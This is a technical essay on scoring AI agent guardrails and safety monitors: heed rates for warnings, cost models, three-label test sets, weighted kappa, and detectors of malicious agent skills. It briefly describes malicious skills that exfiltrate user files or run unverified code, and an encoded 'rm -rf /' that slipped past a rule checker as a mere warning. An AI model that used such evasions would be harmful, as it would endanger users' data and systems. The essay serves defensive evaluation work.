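
If people heed two guardrails' warnings equally often, the break-even heed rate is the extra share of threats that one blocks divided by the extra share that the other warns about. In the 2012 antivirus test, AhnLab blocked 64 more threats than Webroot, and Webroot left 154 more to the user, so the break-even rate was 64 / 154 = 0.42. Half credit ranked Webroot higher only because 0.5 is greater than 0.42. To match ESET, Webroot would have needed a heed rate of 0.89.

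If the result is above 1, no heed rate can change the order. BullGuard blocked 1,963 of the 2,006 threats and left 36 to the user. Webroot would have needed a heed rate of 156 / 118 = 1.32 to match it, so BullGuard protected more computers however users answered.

The measured heed rates for agents fall on both sides of 0.4.

| Source of the heed rate | q | Guard A prevents | Guard B prevents | Better guardrail |
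|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | 63.4% | 70% | Guard B |
| Yan, user rules | 0.332 | 68.3% | 70% | Guard B |
| AV-Comparatives' half credit | 0.5 | 72.5% | 70% | Guard A |
| Yan, model review | 0.539 | 73.5% | 70% | Guard A |
| Yan, every action | 0.597 | 74.9% | 70% | Guard A |

Guard A's vendor could cite real data from Yan's every-action condition, and Guard B's vendor could cite real data from Anthropic. Yan's study alone supports either ranking, depending on the condition. The 0.332 also comes from only 35 participants, many of whom answered several prompts, so the true rate for that condition could plausibly be above 0.4, even before allowing for the selection effect Yan describes.

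The choice of study therefore affects the score, just as the choice of counting rule did. But people can run a test to settle whether a coding agent's users are more like Anthropic's testers or Yan's participants, whereas they can't test whether a warning is "really" a detection.

If both guardrails warn, each needs its own heed rate, because assuming a common q would throw away the advantage of the better-worded warning.

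### When a warning is worth issuing

The prevention rate covers only harmful cases, so changing an allow to a warning can never lower it. A guardrail that warns on everything would have a prevention rate of q, which might look respectable, but its constant warnings would infuriate users. To decide whether a warning is worth issuing, an operator also needs to account for the disruption it causes when the action is harmless.

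Suppose a guardrail is looking at one action, such as deleting `old_reports`. Six quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the action is harmful.
- H is the cost if the harm happens.
- F is the cost of losing a harmless action.
- q is the heed rate.
- r is the share of users who give up a harmless action because of the warning.
- c is the friction, the cost of the time and attention that each warning takes.

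The expected cost of a verdict is its average cost over many similar actions.

- Allow: pH
- Warn: p(1 − q)H + (1 − p)rF + c
- Block: (1 − p)F

Allowing an action incurs a loss of H whenever the action is harmful, and blocking it incurs a loss of F whenever it is harmless. A warning leads to three kinds of loss: harm when the user carries on, harmless work that users abandon, and friction. A block is assumed to prevent the harm completely, which is reasonable for a single action but not for everything an agent might do next.

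Let H = 100, F = 10, r = 0.1 and c = 0.5. The harm is then ten times as bad as losing a harmless action, and one user in ten abandons harmless work after a warning. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Warn, q = 0.5 | Warn, q = 0.1 | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 11.3 | 19.3 | 8.0 |

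The operator should allow the action at 1% and block it at 20%. At 5%, the operator should warn if half of users heed the warning, but allow the action if only a tenth do.

The exact limits come from comparing the costs in pairs. A warning is cheaper than an allow if the harm it prevents, pqH, exceeds what it costs in abandoned work and friction, (1 − p)rF + c. Solving for p gives:

p > (rF + c) / (qH + rF) = 1.5 / 51 = 2.9%

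A warning is cheaper than a block if the harm that users let through, plus the friction, costs less than the harmless work it saves. That means p(1 − q)H + c < (1 − p)(1 − r)F, or:

p < ((1 − r)F − c) / ((1 − q)H + (1 − r)F) = 8.5 / 59 = 14.4%

With q = 0.5, warning therefore has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between 2.9% and 14.4%. With q = 0.1, the lower limit rises to 13.6% and the upper limit falls to 8.6%. The lower limit is then above the upper limit, so the operator should never warn. It should allow actions with a probability of harm below F / (H + F) = 9.1% and block the rest.

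The lowest heed rate at which a warning can ever be the cheapest choice comes from setting the two limits equal:

q > r + c(1/H + 1/F)

In the example this is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.155. For a warning to be worthwhile, users must stop more often on harmful actions than on harmless ones, by enough to outweigh the interruption. Giving half credit amounts to assuming that q and r are both 0.5, which leaves no margin, so half credit never favours a warning.

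If nobody heeds warnings (q = 0), the expected loss from warning is pH + (1 − p)rF + c, which exceeds the loss from allowing by (1 − p)rF + c. Warning is therefore worse than allowing in this case, however likely the harm is. The block-only rule doesn't capture this difference because it treats warning and allowing as the same verdict.

The measured heed rates give very different ranges, here with the same values for the other quantities.

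| Source of the heed rate | q | Probabilities of harm at which to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | None |
| Yan, user rules | 0.332 | 4.4% to 11.2% |
| Yan, model review | 0.539 | 2.7% to 15.4% |
| Yan, every action | 0.597 | 2.5% to 17.2% |

The r of 0.1 is within the range of 8.3% to 14.2% from the approval-screen study. We don't know how often Anthropic's testers refused harmless commands. If they almost never did, the required heed rate would fall to about 0.055, and their heed rate of 0.136 would be enough to justify some warnings.

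### Costs and the mix of cases

The model can also be used to compare whole guardrails. On the test set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless cases, Guard A's 97 warnings add 48.5 to its loss through friction and another 72 through abandoned harmless work. Including these losses raises the heed rate at which Guard A matches Guard B from 0.40 to 0.45. The half-credit rule would still favour Guard A, but by less than it first appeared.

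A realistic mix of cases changes the picture much more. On the test set, 25 of Guard A's 97 warnings concern harmful actions, or 26%. With q = 0.5, a probability of 26% is above the range for warnings, so the guardrail should have blocked those cases instead. But if only 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, the probability of harm behind one of Guard A's warnings is 0.3%. The guardrail should then have allowed the same cases without comment. (These are averages, and individual cases will vary.)

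In that mix, Guard A costs more than Guard B even if every warned user stops, because its nearly 8,000 false warnings cost about 12,000 and its 25 correct ones save at most 2,500. If the harm were ten times worse, with H = 1,000, the range of harm probabilities where a warning is the best verdict would move down to between 0.3% and 1.7%. Guard A's warnings would barely fall inside that range, and its blocks, with a 2.9% probability of harm, would be above it. Warning and blocking would then each be the best verdict for the prompts that receive them, but Guard A would still need a heed rate of about 0.88 to beat Guard B.

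So a guardrail's cut-offs can be right for a test set but badly wrong in use. To judge whether a guardrail warns at the right moments, an evaluator has to state how common harm is and how much worse it is than a lost action, neither of which is needed to calculate the detection rate or the pass rate.

### Chow's rule and three-way decisions

Decision theorists have studied the same problem for decades. In work on character recognition from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow asked when a machine should decline to guess a character and pass it to someone else. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and c for declining, the machine should decline whenever its best guess has a probability of being right below 1 − c. Declining is called the "reject option", where "reject" means setting aside a case as too uncertain, not blocking a user's request.

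Chow's rule for two possible answers is a special case of the warning model, with H = F = 1, q = 1 and r = 0. These values mean that both errors are equally bad and the person who gets the case always decides correctly. The range for warnings then runs from c to 1 − c, as in Chow's rule. It disappears once c reaches 0.5, because a coin toss would then do no worse than asking.

Applying the rule directly to guardrails would produce far too many warnings. With H = 100, F = 10 and c = 0.5, it would be worth asking a perfect recipient about every action with a probability of harm between 0.5% and 95%. For a recipient with q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the range shrinks to between 2.9% and 14.4%. Most of the apparent value of handing a hard case to the recipient comes from assuming that the recipient will get it right.

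Three-way decision theory, which the computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed from rough sets, drops that assumption. A decision-maker can accept, reject or defer, and each choice has its own loss in each state of the world. Two cut-offs on the probability then separate the three choices. Putting the losses for a guardrail's three verdicts into Yao's formulas gives the same two limits as before. The lower limit can again exceed the upper one, in which case deferring is never the best choice.

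Deferring in Yao's theory often means gathering more information, as when a doctor orders another test before deciding on treatment. A guardrail can sometimes do this too, for example by checking whether `old_reports` has a backup before asking the user about it. The check takes some time, but it might come closer to Chow's perfect recipient than a user who has already answered 50 prompts.

### Reviewers who tire

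The cost model holds q fixed, but q can change with the number of warnings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for a guardrail that either lets a coding agent's action run or sends it to a human reviewer. Turan labelled the 125 test actions as safe, needing approval or deserving a block. Each combination of label and verdict has a cost.

| Correct label | Guardrail lets the action run | Guardrail asks the reviewer |
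|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The penalty for missing an action that deserves a block is therefore 50 times the penalty for an unnecessary question. If an action is either safe or deserves a block, asking is worthwhile once the probability that it deserves a block exceeds 2%.

With these penalties, the guardrail scored best by asking about almost everything. This isn't surprising, since 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or a block. Asking about all of them would give an average penalty of 0.58 per action, compared with 14.5 for allowing all of them. But the calculation assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake, and Turan's main result comes from dropping that assumption.

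In the simulation, the reviewer judges the first C actions perfectly and then gets steadily worse:

reliability after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity, C, of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability falls to 50% by the 50th review and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th. Turan then varied how often the guardrail sent actions for review and counted the dangerous actions that either the guardrail or the tired reviewer allowed to run.

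| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guardrail asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them, whichever capacity Turan chose. The extra questions mostly used up attention that the reviewer needed for the dangerous actions.

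Turan acknowledges the limits of this result. The decline in reliability is assumed rather than measured, and the finding that too many questions make things worse follows directly from that assumption. The 50:1 ratio is also a choice, and a smaller one would have made the guardrail ask less often. All the results use the same small set of deliberately difficult actions, labelled by one person. Three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on the labels, and Turan warns that they are a stand-in for human annotators.

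The simulated reviewer is also more careful than most real ones, because it starts out perfect. The decline among Anthropic's testers had roughly the shape Turan assumes, but it started from a far lower point, so the percentages in the table are best read as an illustration.

Even so, the effect could reverse the benefit of extra warnings. The version of Guard A that warns on every harmful case it doesn't block raises the warned share of harmful cases from 25% to 40%, so at any fixed heed rate it prevents more harm. But if the extra warnings cut the heed rate from 17% to 5% (the early and late rates among Anthropic's testers), the prevention rate falls from 64.3% (60% + 0.17 × 25%) to 62% (60% + 0.05 × 40%).

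## Test cases whose correct answer is a warning

A test set labelled only "harmful" and "harmless" can't show whether a guardrail warns at the right moments. It also needs a middle label for cases whose correct answer is "warn".

### A table with nine cells

With three labels and three verdicts, the two-by-two table becomes three by three. Suppose an evaluator reviews Guard A's 1,000 test cases and relabels 100 of them as deserving a warning, 30 from the harmful group and 70 from the harmless group. Guard A's verdicts stay the same.

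| Correct answer | Guard A allows | Guard A warns | Guard A blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 770 | 50 | 10 | 830 |
| Warn | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |
| Block | 10 | 7 | 53 | 70 |

The evaluator can now score Guard A without a counting rule, because a warning is right if the label is "warn" and wrong otherwise. Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases where the verdict matches the label. For Guard A, it is (770 + 40 + 53) / 1,000 = 86.3%.

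Exact-match accuracy treats every error alike, so allowing a dangerous action lowers the score no more than warning about a harmless one. As with two labels, a program that allows everything can score well. Here it would score 83.0%, only a little less than Guard A. A guardrail that cannot warn will get all 100 cases where a warning is correct wrong, so it cannot score above 90%.

Guard A warned on 40 of the 100 cases labelled "warn", a recall of 40%. It gave 97 warnings in total, and 40 were correct, a precision of 41%. Its F1 is 93.1% for "allow", 40.6% for "warn" and 71.6% for "block". The plain average of the three, called macro-F1, is 68.4%. This is far below the exact-match accuracy because the "warn" label makes up a third of macro-F1 but only a tenth of the cases.

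Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report macro-F1 for OSGuard, where the labels are "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe". They also compare two guardrails built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction had 82% precision and 21% recall on unsafe actions, while a guardrail made from a plain prompt had 77% precision and 48% recall. Neither recall figure includes unsafe actions that the guardrail labelled "unrelated", so a buyer who wants to know how many unsafe actions would have run needs the whole "unsafe" row of the table.

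### What the middle label means

A middle label can mean that the harm is real but moderate. In AgentTrust, Yang first gives each action a risk level based on whether someone can undo it, how far its effects reach and whether it involves passwords or keys. Actions with no risk or low risk are then labelled "allow", those with medium risk "warn", and those with high or critical risk "block". Displaying a project's `README.md` file is therefore "allow", while displaying `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, is "warn". It is clear what the second command does, and a user might reasonably accept the risk.

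A "warn" label can also mean that nobody knows enough to tell whether the action is harmful. Deleting the folder `old_reports` is such a case, and so is an upload command in Yang's error analysis, which is harmless or catastrophic depending on the file it sends. More information would reveal the right answer in both cases. If a guardrail checks for a backup of `old_reports`, finds one and allows the deletion, it has made a better decision than a guardrail that warned, but exact matching against the "warn" label counts that decision as an error.

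Finally, people may agree on the facts but disagree about policy. A violent scene in a story might be fine in a tool for novelists but unacceptable in a homework app for children. Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label suits such cases because each operator can treat it as safe or unsafe. Once the operator has chosen a policy, the right answer is usually "allow" or "block", since the user doesn't set the policy and a warning would help them little.

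A guardrail's warning may not mean the same thing as a "warn" label in the test set. One of AgentTrust's test cases is a disguised version of `rm -rf /`, with the letters written as numeric codes inside another command. The correct answer is "block". AgentTrust gave a medium-risk warning because it can decode only the outer layer of such commands, whereas "warn" in the test set stands for moderate harm.

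### AgentTrust's three scores

AgentTrust lets warned actions run and has a fourth verdict, "review". Of the 300 actions in its main test set, 133 are labelled "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block". The published counts include no "review" labels, although an appendix gives "review" as the expected answer for the upload command.

Yang reports three scores:

- Verdict accuracy is the exact-match accuracy over all 300 cases.
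- The false negative rate is the share of "block" cases that AgentTrust allows or warns about.
- The false positive rate is the share of "allow" cases that get any verdict except "allow".

| Correct answer | Verdict: allow | Verdict: warn | Verdict: block | Verdict: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Correct | False positive | False positive | False positive |
| Warn | Error in neither rate | Correct | Error in neither rate | Error in neither rate |
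| Block | Miss | Miss | Correct | Error in neither rate |

On "allow" and "block" cases, a warning is always wrong. The "warn" cases affect only the accuracy. Two guardrails could both get every "allow" and "block" case right, while one blocks all 38 "warn" cases and the other allows them all. Both would have error rates of 0% and an accuracy of 262 / 300 = 87.3%, so the three scores don't show whether a guardrail stops every moderately risky action or none of them.

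That 87.3% is also the highest accuracy a guardrail with only two outcomes can reach. AgentTrust's rules score 95.0%, so part of their lead over two-outcome guardrails comes from being able to warn.

A "review" verdict on a "block" case doesn't count as a miss, which is sensible because the action waits for a person or a second policy. But it still lowers accuracy, because "review" is not the labelled answer. A guardrail that sent everything for review would have an accuracy of 0% even though it missed nothing.

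Yang publishes the results as percentages, but the label counts make it possible to recover the number of cases behind each one.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Correct | False positives | Misses | Errors in neither rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 148 | 0 | 114 | 38 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 44.7% | 134 | 128 | 0 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model | 82.3% | 247 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
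| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 285 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| AgentTrust, rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 264 | 12 | 1 | 23 |

There are 38 "warn" cases. The pattern list and NeMo Guardrails never warn and, as expected, each has exactly 38 errors in the last column. DeepSeek-V3 has 40, so at least two of its errors must be "review" verdicts on "block" cases.

### Fewer misses, lower accuracy

In the combined version, DeepSeek-V3 also checks every action that the rules don't block, and AgentTrust uses the stricter verdict. This cut the false negative rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 88.0%, so the last two rows of the table seem to conflict.

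Yang attributes the fall to false positives, arguing that they outweigh the avoided misses because the test sets contain more safe actions than dangerous ones. The counts don't support this. The combined version made 9 more false positives and 6 fewer misses, which accounts for only 3 of its 21 extra errors. The other 18 are not counted in either the false-positive rate or the miss rate.

Results on a larger test set of 630 actions contradict the explanation more clearly. The set has 188 "allow" cases, 98 "warn" cases and 344 "block" cases, so dangerous actions outnumber safe ones. With the second opinion, false positives rose from 4 to 9 and misses fell from 22 to 1. Those changes alone would have raised accuracy, but it fell from 95.4% to 90.5% because errors that count as neither false positives nor misses rose from 3 to 50.

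Most of these extra errors were probably cases where the rules had correctly warned and the second opinion led to a block or a review. On the 300-case set, at most 6 of the 18 can be former misses that turned into "review" verdicts, so the other 12 or more must be correct warnings that were changed. This fits Yang's observation that DeepSeek-V3 tends to escalate routine commands.

Whether the combined version is worse therefore depends on how much the operator minds having moderately risky actions blocked. Yang recommends it where an undetected dangerous action would be very harmful, and the rules alone for everyday developer tools, where refusals annoy users. That advice is reasonable, but neither error rate includes the blocked "warn" cases, so the combined version's false positive rate of 9.0% understates how often it would interrupt users.

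The 95.0% is also open to doubt because Yang, the paper's only author, labelled the 300 cases and used them to develop the rules. The rules agree with at least 33 of the 38 "warn" labels, but another labeller might have drawn the line between "warn" and "block" elsewhere. Yang suggests that outsiders measure how far they agree with the labels.

The 630-case set was meant to be more independent, because Yang wrote it after fixing an earlier version of the rules. But when a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. Yang acknowledges this and does not present the result as performance on unseen cases. The result shows that the current rules fit the cases they were patched for, which is much weaker evidence about new commands than a result on unseen cases would be.

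### Keeping, merging or dropping the middle cases

ReasoningShield is a classifier for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Li and colleagues define its middle level, "Potentially Harmful", as reasoning that reveals something that could help with a harmful request, but not the specific steps needed to carry it out. For example, naming the general stages of building a bomb would be "Potentially Harmful", while giving usable instructions would be "Harmful".

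Of the 2,200 test cases, 1,238 are safe, 334 potentially harmful and 628 harmful. Li and colleagues first score all three levels separately.

| Correct level | Share labelled correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| Potentially Harmful | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| Harmful | 98.9% | 91.9% |

The middle column and the label counts together imply an exact-match accuracy of about 91%. The middle level is the hardest, but the errors are not just random noise. When Li and colleagues trained models of different sizes in the same way, accuracy on the middle level rose from 65.4% for the smallest to 83.7% for one with 32 billion parameters. Such a large improvement would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary.

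To compare ReasoningShield with guardrails that have only two labels, Li and colleagues merge "Potentially Harmful" with "Harmful", so a classifier isn't penalized for confusing the two. This scoring is fair if an operator will block both, but not if they plan to block one and warn about the other.

Whether the middle verdict counts as safe or unsafe changes which errors the classifier makes. On WildGuard-Test, which has only safe and harmful labels, ReasoningShield had 88.0% recall and 83.0% precision when its middle verdict counted as unsafe, and 72.0% recall and 96.4% precision when it counted as safe.

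If the test set has middle labels too, merging them into safe or unsafe also changes how many cases count as harmful. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) labels individual tool calls as safe, controversial or unsafe. One part of its test set has 206 safe calls, 315 controversial and 210 unsafe. If controversial calls count as unsafe ("strict mode"), 72% of the calls are unsafe, compared with 29% if they count as safe ("loose mode").

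Strict mode can make a useless guardrail look good. A program that flagged every call in that part of the test set would have an F1 of 83.6% in strict mode and 44.6% in loose mode. Mou and colleagues report strict-mode results in their main comparison, where the guardrail ShieldAgent-THU has an F1 of 82.6%, slightly worse than flagging everything.

An evaluator could avoid these choices by dropping every case with a middle label. This is safer than dropping the cases on which a guardrail warned, because the guardrail cannot influence which cases are dropped. AgentTrust's two error rates would not change, since they already exclude the "warn" cases. The accuracy of NeMo Guardrails would rise from 44.7% to 134 / 262 = 51.1%, which is a fairer figure for a guardrail that can't warn. But the test would no longer measure whether any guardrail warns when it should, even though users would still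 encounter such cases.

Li and colleagues drop a much narrower group. Three researchers labelled each test case independently, and a case stayed in only if at least two agreed. The dropped cases are those that one researcher called safe, another potentially harmful and the third harmful. Dropping them is defensible because they have no agreed answer to score against. Cases stay in as "Potentially Harmful" only if at least two researchers chose that label, so it isn't used for every disagreement. However, the test leaves out the most disputed cases, on which a guardrail may perform worst.

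### Giving credit for near misses

Exact matching gives no credit for being close. When Mou and colleagues trained their guardrail, for example, calling an unsafe action "safe" received the same penalty as calling it "controversial". Some evaluators prefer a score that penalises larger errors more.

The best-known one is weighted kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses it to compare a model's grades with human ones, so that a grade one step off counts as a smaller disagreement than a grade three steps off. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) gives the formula:

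weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed count) / (sum of weight × expected count)

The sums run over all the cells of the table. The expected count is the number of cases a cell would contain if the verdicts were unrelated to the labels. Guard A allowed 825 of the 1,000 cases, so by chance it would have allowed about 58 of the 70 "block" cases (70 × 0.825). It actually allowed 10. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

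The weight of an error depends on the distance between the verdict and the label. With linear weights, an error of one step (such as "warn" instead of "block") has a weight of 1 and an error of two steps has a weight of 2. With quadratic weights, these become 1 and 4. Guard A scores 0.628 with linear weights and 0.705 with quadratic ones.

Both versions treat the step from "allow" to "warn" as equal to the step from "warn" to "block". *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) describes the same objection to using the score for essays, where the gap between grades 1 and 2 may not equal the gap between 4 and 5. The assumption can be badly wrong for guardrails. If every user dismisses the warnings, changing "allow" to "warn" on a dangerous action prevents no harm, while changing "warn" to "block" prevents all of it.

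Suppose Guard A's developer can make one of two changes to its verdicts on the 70 "block" cases.

| Change | Extra harmful actions stopped if nobody heeds warnings | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.628 | 0.705 |
| Turn 7 warnings into blocks | 7 | 0.650 | 0.723 |
| Turn 7 allows into warnings | 0 | 0.649 | 0.738 |

The two changes score almost the same with linear weights. With quadratic weights, the change that stops nothing scores higher, because it replaces seven errors weighted 4 each with errors weighted 1.

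*Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) explains that linear kappa is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas for the two-by-two tables made by merging neighbouring categories, which connects it to the counting rules. Merging "allow" with "warn" gives a block-only table, on which Guard A's kappa is 0.694. Merging "warn" with "block" gives an any-flag table, on which its kappa is 0.597. The any-flag table gets about two thirds of the weight in Guard A's linear kappa. That share depends on the mix of labels and verdicts, not on how much the evaluator cares about stopping harm.

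Linear weights also make the half-credit assumption used in antivirus testing. On a "block" case, the penalty for a warning is half the penalty for an allow, which would be right if half of warned users stopped. An evaluator who has measured the fraction of warned users who stop, q, could set the warning penalty to 1 − q times the allow penalty. If q is zero, the two penalties are equal, so warning instead of allowing doesn't reduce the total penalty on these cases.

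The method permits custom weights, which "can be any, depending on the problem at hand", according to *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019). But choosing them gives the evaluator another way to influence the result. *Do they agree?* (2015) examines an Italian research assessment that compared expert reviews of articles with ratings based on publication data. For the same ratings, kappa was 0.32 with linear weights and 0.38 with weights the assessment agency had designed and preferred. A guardrail evaluator who designs weights should therefore fix them before seeing the results and explain the intended penalty for each error.

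## How far the choice moves published results

Readers can check how much a counting rule changes the results only if the evaluator publishes more than the final scores. Two evaluations publish enough for a partial check. A comparison of skill detectors counts only blocks but gives the causes of the misses, and Qwen3Guard's developers report its scores with the middle label counted once as safe and once as unsafe.

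### Six detectors reduced to "blocked" or "not blocked"

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tests six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign agent skills. In its opening example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets includes an instruction to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

The detectors give their results in different forms, so the researchers needed a block rule for each one.

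| Detector | What it produces | Counts as blocked if |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | "Clean", "suspicious" or "malicious" | The verdict is "malicious" |
| skillscan-security | Findings with a severity and a confidence | A confident finding matches a blocking rule, or the combined score reaches 70 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Findings graded by severity | Any finding is "high" or "critical" |
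| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Findings, a risk score and a recommendation | It recommends not installing the skill |
| skill-vetter | A written report with a verdict | The verdict is "do not install" |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Findings and a safety score out of 100 | The score is 60 or lower |

All of these are block-only rules. Most use the detector's own verdict, but AI-Infra-Guard doesn't give one, so the researchers chose a cut-off. They counted a skill as blocked if it had at least one high-severity finding or two medium ones, and as allowed if its only finding was a single medium one.

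ClawHub's engine blocked 66 of the 886 malicious skills (7.4%) and none of the benign ones. Its precision is therefore 100%, but its F1 is 13.9%. The study doesn't report how many malicious or benign skills the engine labeled "suspicious".

The researchers also removed the middle cases from the test set. They reviewed 350 skills from public hubs and labelled some "risky" (legitimate in purpose but able to do harm) and others "suspicious" (unclear in intent). They excluded both groups because the detectors do not explicitly distinguish them. Going by the published counts, this removed 54 skills, or 15%. ClawHub's engine does have a "suspicious" verdict, but it depends on which rules a skill matches, not on the author's intent.

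### Misses in which the detector found the payload

The researchers then sorted all 3,178 misses by cause, counting each combination of detector, mode and model separately. In many cases, the detector had found the payload (the malicious code or instruction) but rated it too low to block the skill. For example, skillscan-security flagged a skill that uploaded customer data, but labelled the problem undeclared network access and rated it "medium". A user could read this finding and still install the skill, so it works much like a dismissible warning.

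Two of the detectors, skill-scanner and skillspector, can run with fixed rules alone (static mode) or with a language model as well. In static mode, skill-scanner blocked 320 malicious skills and graded the payload too low in another 134. Counting those 134 as detections raises its detection rate from 320 / 886 = 36.1% to (320 + 134) / 886 = 51.2%. The same change raises skillspector's rate from 461 / 886 = 52.0% to (461 + 139) / 886 = 67.7%.

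These higher rates come from adding up the study's counts; the study does not publish them. The table shows the same calculation for every detector. The last four rows combine the results for three language models, so each skill appears up to three times. Failed scans are left out.

| Detector | Blocked | Graded too low | Malicious cases | Detection rate, blocks only | With low-graded findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
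| ClawHub's engine | 66 | 10 | 886 | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| skill-scanner, static | 320 | 134 | 886 | 36.1% | 51.2% |
| skillspector, static | 461 | 139 | 886 | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| skillscan-security | 709 | 27 | 833 | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| skillspector with a language model | 2,202 | 203 | 2,656 | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 2,243 | 28 | 2,655 | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| skill-scanner with a language model | 2,458 | 119 | 2,658 | 92.5% | 97.0% |
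| skill-vetter | 2,479 | 0 | 2,656 | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Including low-graded findings raises detection rates by between 0 and almost 16 points, and it changes the order of the detectors that use a language model. When only blocks count, skill-vetter has the highest detection rate and skillspector the lowest. When low-graded findings also count, skill-scanner overtakes skill-vetter, and skillspector overtakes AI-Infra-Guard.

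Labelling errors matter much less. The researchers found six skills that the original datasets had probably mislabelled as malicious, and removing them would raise static skill-scanner's detection rate only from 36.1% to 36.4%.

Some misses shouldn't earn credit even though the detector found the payload. AI-Infra-Guard checks its own findings before it writes the final report, and in 324 of its 412 misses it dismissed the relevant finding then. Counting these misses would raise its detection rate to 97.7%, but it makes more sense to leave them out because a finding that never reaches the user can't serve as a warning. Similarly, the 90.5% for skillspector may be slightly too high because the researchers also counted a finding as "graded low" if it appeared only in the static report.

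The researchers call a harder case "conditional acceptance". In 19 of its misses, skill-vetter identified the danger and told the user to fix it before installing the skill, but did not block the installation. One skill, `project-init`, contained a hook that downloaded and ran unverified code. Skill-vetter advised the user to remove the hook or check the code first.

Counting the 19 cases as detections would raise skill-vetter's rate from 93.3% to 94.1%. A user who follows the advice gets a working skill without the dangerous part, which is arguably better than a block. But if an agent installs the skill automatically, nobody removes the hook. The researchers treat these cases as errors, and their improved instructions require skill-vetter to judge each skill as supplied, before any repair, which is safer for a hub that acts only on the final verdict.

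### Counting every finding

The higher detection rates don't measure false alarms. Static skill-scanner blocked 12.0% of benign skills, but this figure isn't comparable with the 51.2%, which follows a different counting rule. The study doesn't report what share of benign skills had only low-graded findings.

The rescoring also gives detectors credit that a user might not. The researchers counted a finding only if it identified the actual payload, which they could check because they knew where it was. A user sees that finding listed with all the others and has to work out which one matters.

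Public results from ClawHub suggest how long those lists would be. Researchers collected skillspector's reports on 84,560 of the hub's skills and found that 91.4% of the skills had at least one finding of low severity or above. For AI-Infra-Guard, the figure was 55.2%. Malicious skills seem to be rare, since an earlier survey they cite confirmed only 157 among 98,380. That survey will have missed some, but probably at most a small fraction of the two tools' findings point to real attacks.

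If every finding counted as a flag, skillspector would flag nearly the whole hub. In the test, its static mode blocked 52.0% of malicious skills and 17.3% of benign ones, a difference of 34.7 points. If it flagged 91.4% of benign skills, the difference could be at most 8.6 points, which would require flagging every malicious skill.

The public reports recommend against installing 45.8% of the hub's skills, whereas skillspector blocked 7.0% to 22.2% of the benign test skills, depending on its mode and model. This comparison is rough because the hub's skills may differ from those in the test, and the benign test skills may be easier to clear.

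The test set provides some evidence that low-graded findings are weak. The rule that caught the customer-data upload flagged 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones, a ratio of only about 1.6. The researchers point out that blocking every skill this rule flags would also reject many benign ones.

### Qwen3Guard in strict and loose mode

In Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, the "Controversial" label counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 in both modes for each benchmark, but its results tables don't include precision or recall.

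The two F1 scores still limit what precision and recall can be. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the "Controversial" cases, so switching to loose mode can't increase either the detections or the false positives. Let r be the recall and k the number of false positives per harmful case. Then:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + k), so k = r(2 / F1 − 1) − 1

On Aegis, a set of prompts with a fairly strict safety policy, the largest model has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. If r is recall and k is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmful prompts, then k = 1.188r − 1 in strict mode, which is at most 0.188 because r is at most 1. In loose mode, k = 1.632r − 1. Loose mode can't produce more false positives than strict mode, so k must again be between 0 and 0.188. Loose recall must therefore be between 1 / 1.632 = 61% and 1.188 / 1.632 = 73%.

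The table applies this method to the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores come from Qwen's tables, and the ranges are calculated from them.

| Prompt benchmark | F1, strict / loose | Recall, strict | Recall, loose | Precision, strict | Precision, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9% / 82.8% | 71–100% | 71–100% | 53–67% | 71–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8% / 81.3% | 68–100% | 68–100% | 52–69% | 68–100% |
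| Aegis | 91.4% / 76.0% | 84–100% | 61–73% | 84–100% | 79–100% |
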